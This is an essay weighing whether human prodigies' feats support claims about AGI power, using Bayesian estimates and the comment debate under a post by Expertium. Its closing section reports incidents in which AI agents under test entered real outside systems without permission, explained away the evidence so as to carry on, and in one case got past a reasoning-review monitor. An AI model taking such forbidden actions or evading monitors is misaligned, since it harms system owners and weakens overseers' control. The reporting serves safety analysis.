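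The feats do show that people misjudge what is possible. Anyone who gave Rainbolt no chance of identifying Indonesia from a picture of blue sky was wrong and should be less sure next time, though it is difficult to say by how much. Suppose someone dismisses 1,000 reported feats as impossible, and 50 of them turn out to be real. That person was right 95% of the time, but an opponent could make them seem unreliable by listing only the 50 mistakes. To measure the error rate, we would also have to count the claims they correctly dismissed, such as mind-reading and perpetual motion.

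In this invented example, the right correction is from "impossible" to "about one in twenty". Someone deciding how carefully to guard a dangerous machine should behave very differently at a 5% chance than at zero.

### Why five prodigies barely change the odds

Expertium also suggests that if natural intelligence makes these feats possible, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-like breadth, could do far more. This argument requires the feats to be evidence that intelligence brings broad power.

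Evidence favours a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes that evidence more likely than its rivals do. Here the rivals are roughly these:

- **Broad power:** general intelligence gives people extraordinary abilities across many fields.
- **Specialised skill:** extraordinary abilities come mostly from long practice in one field, with some talent for it.

Both predict that a world of eight billion people will contain a few exceptional specialists. The following table shows how rare such people could be before we should be surprised to find five of them. It assumes that everyone has the same small chance of becoming one, independently of everyone else.

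| Chance that a given person becomes a dazzling specialist | Expected number in the world | Probability of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 500 million | 16 | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 90% |
| 1 in 2 billion | 4 | 37% |

Five such people would count against a hypothesis only if it made them almost unbelievably rare, and neither of these does.

Bayes' rule turns this into a change of belief. If B is broad power, S is specialised skill and E is the existence of a few dazzling specialists, then:

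P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / [P(E | B) × P(B) + P(E | S) × P(S)]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that intelligence brings broad power. The reader puts the chance of finding a few exceptional specialists at 0.99 if it does and 0.95 if it does not. Finding them raises the reader's probability of broad power to 0.99 × 0.5 / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 51%. A reader who started at 90% would end at about 90.4%.

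The five people are best treated as one piece of evidence, since a longer list of names adds little to the fact that a few specialists exist. Even counting them separately, and so applying the same likelihoods five times, would only bring the probability to 55%.

Finding a person who learned several unrelated feats to championship level, each in a few months, could change the reader's mind much more. Suppose the chance of finding such a person is 30% if intelligence brings broad power and 1% if skill is specialised. Finding one would then raise an undecided reader's confidence that intelligence brings broad power from 50% to 97%. A thorough search that found nobody would lower it from 50% to 41%.

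In the comments on Expertium's post, a critic asked for almost exactly this evidence, wanting to know whether any very smart humans had acquired several seemingly magical abilities. The reply cited language models with knowledge of many fields, which is relevant to what AI can do but doesn't answer the question about people.

The numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks specialised skill makes such feats much less likely will get a different answer. But they help explain why the examples persuade some people so easily. The critic complained that the argument convinced only people who already accepted a certain model of intelligence. By this calculation, neither those people nor people who doubted the model would change their minds after reading the argument.

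### Chosen clips and missing failures

So far the calculation has taken each feat at face value. We also have to ask how the feat came to our attention.

Suppose one GeoGuessr player gets 50% of very hard pictures right and another gets 10%. Each records 400 attempts and publishes a video of 20 correct guesses. The better player has about 200 correct guesses to choose from and the weaker one about 40, so both have more than enough. A viewer who sees only the video can't tell which player made it. The viewer can rule out a player who is nearly always wrong, but not much else.

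One commenter called Rainbolt's eight-minute video "heavily cherry-picked" and recommended his second channel as a better guide to his real skill. The feats were selected in other ways too. Expertium mentions that Magnus Carlsen can memorise a chess position in two seconds, but concedes that the position came from a famous game. Expertium learned about the hostage negotiator Chris Voss from OpenAI's model o3. A model trained on text about thousands of negotiators can suggest the one with the most impressive story, and readers will not hear about the others.

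We also seldom hear from people who tried and failed. A negotiator who couldn't keep a bank robber from shooting is less likely to sell a course on negotiation, and a gang leader who lost control of his gang while in prison is less likely to be well known. Performers such as Voss also provide much of the explanation for their own success.

Selection can hide successes as well. Joaquín Guzmán is famous partly because the police kept catching him. The world's most skilful manipulator may be someone whose victims never noticed, and who is therefore missing from any list of exceptional people. For skills that work best in secret, the famous cases could understate what people can do. This is a good reason to be unsure about the upper limit of persuasion.

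Sceptics also choose their cases. A list of child prodigies who ended up in dull jobs shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee success, and Expertium's list shows that extraordinary success is possible, but neither list can show how much intelligence usually helps. Measuring that requires choosing whom to study before knowing how they turned out, as in the studies of Scandinavian conscripts.

### The argument under Expertium's post

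Readers argued over most of this in the post's comments. The most persistent critic attributed the feats to connections or to experience in a narrow field. Only Guzmán's feat seemed particularly dangerous to the critic, who saw no convincing link between it and intelligence. The critic also noted that chess engines can beat several people at once, presumably including Carlsen, without being smarter than Carlsen.

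This critic had little doubt that somebody could in principle build a very dangerous AGI. The critic's complaint was that the feats did not help answer the open questions of how long it would take, what it would cost and how centralised it would be.

The critic thought that combining several of these skills would not make someone powerful. Anyone can match Stephen Wiltshire's memory with a camera and Carlsen's chess with an engine, and a person who secretly did both could cheat at tournaments but would not become "god emperor". This argument is right about drawing and chess but less convincing for skills that make one another more useful. For example, a stalker who can work out where any photograph was taken becomes more dangerous if he can also talk his way past a doorman.

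Another commenter compared AI to a superhero who copies the abilities of everyone he meets and can use them all at once. The commenter argued that either some human ability will remain forever out of reach for AI, or AI can become "insanely powerful". The critic answered that this assumed most of the conclusion. Another possibility is that AI systems eventually acquire every human ability, but slowly, at great expense and under the control of many rivals who keep one another in check. Humanity as a whole already has every human ability, and no single person or company controls them all.

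Someone else made a similar point about organisations. Companies and states already combine many people's abilities, so the danger might be an AI that runs one and hires people for whatever it can't do itself. The reply was that an organisation can't copy its best employee. A company that hired Elon Musk would get at most 16 hours of his time a day, whereas an AI with his skills could run as a thousand copies.

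One defender also counted persuasion and Guzmán's handling of his many adversaries as forms of intelligence, to answer the charge that the feats have little to do with it. This makes the rest of the argument harder to prove. If Guzmán's intelligence includes knowing whom to trust and whom to bribe, then predicting that AI will have far more intelligence also means predicting that it will acquire far more of that knowledge. *The Futility of Intelligence* recommends replacing the word "intelligence" with a description of the procedure, and leaves a blank in its model sentence for someone to "fill in details". Here, the details would be what the AI would offer, to whom, and why they would accept.

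The critic then asked what the post could mean if intelligence doesn't lie on some kind of scale. Astral Codex Ten partly answers this by comparing intelligence with physical strength. Bodybuilders try to increase every kind of strength, and end up with more of each than people who don't try. A company that trains a model in every field it can think of is doing much the same. We could fairly call the resulting model more intelligent than a weaker one, even if no single ability explains the improvement.

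Another commenter answered that the name doesn't matter, because people fear AGI for the dangerous capabilities it may develop, and a system that is partly dumb or relies on brute force could still have them. This is correct, and probably the best point in the discussion, but it gives up the claim that intelligence explains the five people's feats. The critic noticed this and replied that superhuman skills from training on narrow problems would suggest a different picture of the risk, with or without AGI. If the cause of a capability doesn't matter, a story about how a human acquired one is of little use, and it would be better to test the AI.

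One reply does rescue the original argument. Its author argued that a more intelligent being gets more information out of each experience and so learns faster. Such a being would acquire magic-like capabilities sooner than people do, and could acquire some that no human ever will. On this view, feats still take practice, but intelligence increases what is learned from it. The finding that more intelligent chess players gained more from the same practice gives this view some support, though only within the human range.

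| Reply to the critics | What happens to the original argument | What would test the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Handling adversaries is a form of intelligence | It survives, but "intelligence" now includes much more | Whether AI systems gain the knowledge and trust that such people have |
| A more intelligent being learns faster | It survives | How quickly more and less capable learners pick up the same new skill |
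| An AI could have all the skills at once | An argument about breadth and copying replaces it | How well one AI system does in many fields |
| A dangerous capability is dangerous whatever produced it | An argument about particular capabilities replaces it | What AI systems can do in realistic tests |
| An AI could act through a company or state | An argument about institutions replaces it | How much authority organisations give to AI, and how they supervise it |

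The last three may be better arguments than the one they replace. They just don't need Carlsen or Rainbolt.

In a later comment under Expertium's post, a reader asked an earlier participant whether AI solutions to open mathematical problems had changed their mind. The examples included two problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Such solutions are more direct evidence than human feats because they come from the machines whose abilities are in dispute.

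### From a capability to a danger

Suppose that the argument succeeded completely, and that one AI could do everything the five people can do. A case for danger would still need several more premises:

- **Goals:** the system, or somebody using it, aims at something harmful, or pursues a harmless aim without enough care.
- **Access:** it can reach the people, money or machines it would need.
- **Opportunity:** a situation arises in which the harmful action would work before anyone could respond.
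- **Failure of safeguards:** the restrictions, monitors and human supervisors do not stop it.

Human feats don't show what goals an advanced AI would have or what access it would get. Voss used his skill to get hostages out alive, and a swindler could use much the same techniques to empty a pensioner's bank account. Their success would show that the techniques can work, but not what an AI with the same skill would want. Guzmán had access because his associates bribed his prison guards. We can't infer from this what access a company will give its AI.

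An example with invented figures shows how much the extra premises matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous capability. If it does, there is a 20% chance that it has a harmful aim, then a 50% chance of access, a 50% chance of an opportunity and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail. The chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5%. If the feats somehow proved that the system had the capability, the chance of harm would double to 1%.

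A 1% chance of harm from one system can still be far too high. With 100 such systems, and independent risks, the chance that at least one causes harm would be 63%. The later premises also depend on the capability. A more capable system may gain internet access without help, or persuade a supervisor to ignore a warning, so proving the capability should also raise the probabilities of those premises.

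Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both report that AI agents entered real outside systems without permission during tests in 2026. These incidents are a kind of evidence about the missing premises that no human feat provides.

Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond completing their assigned task. It blamed recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. An AI can therefore do harm without a hostile aim. The company had first explained the incidents by saying that the models believed their targets were part of a simulation. It later regretted making such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Voss's account of the siege has the same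 weakness. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to examine the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not. The evidence on safeguards is more limited, because the models ran without the protections in Anthropic's public products, as is normal in security tests. When the company later checked its monitors, it found that the newest live ones reliably caught this behaviour. But one type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This is more relevant than a bank siege in 1993 to the concern that an AI might talk its way past a guard, although the guard here was software.

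Anthropic also counted the cases in which nothing went wrong, and its figures show how much depends on what one counts:

| What Anthropic examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| About 481 million records of its models at work, from many kinds of test and training | Four incidents, or one in 120 million |
| About 141,000 records of security tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet | Three of those incidents, or one in 47,000 |
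| Simulated repeats of a faulty test that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems | Severely harmful action in about 80% of runs by Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident |

The first and last figures differ so much partly because the model had no opportunity to misbehave in most of the records behind the first, while the researchers built one into every run behind the last. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30% of the simulated runs. They took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.
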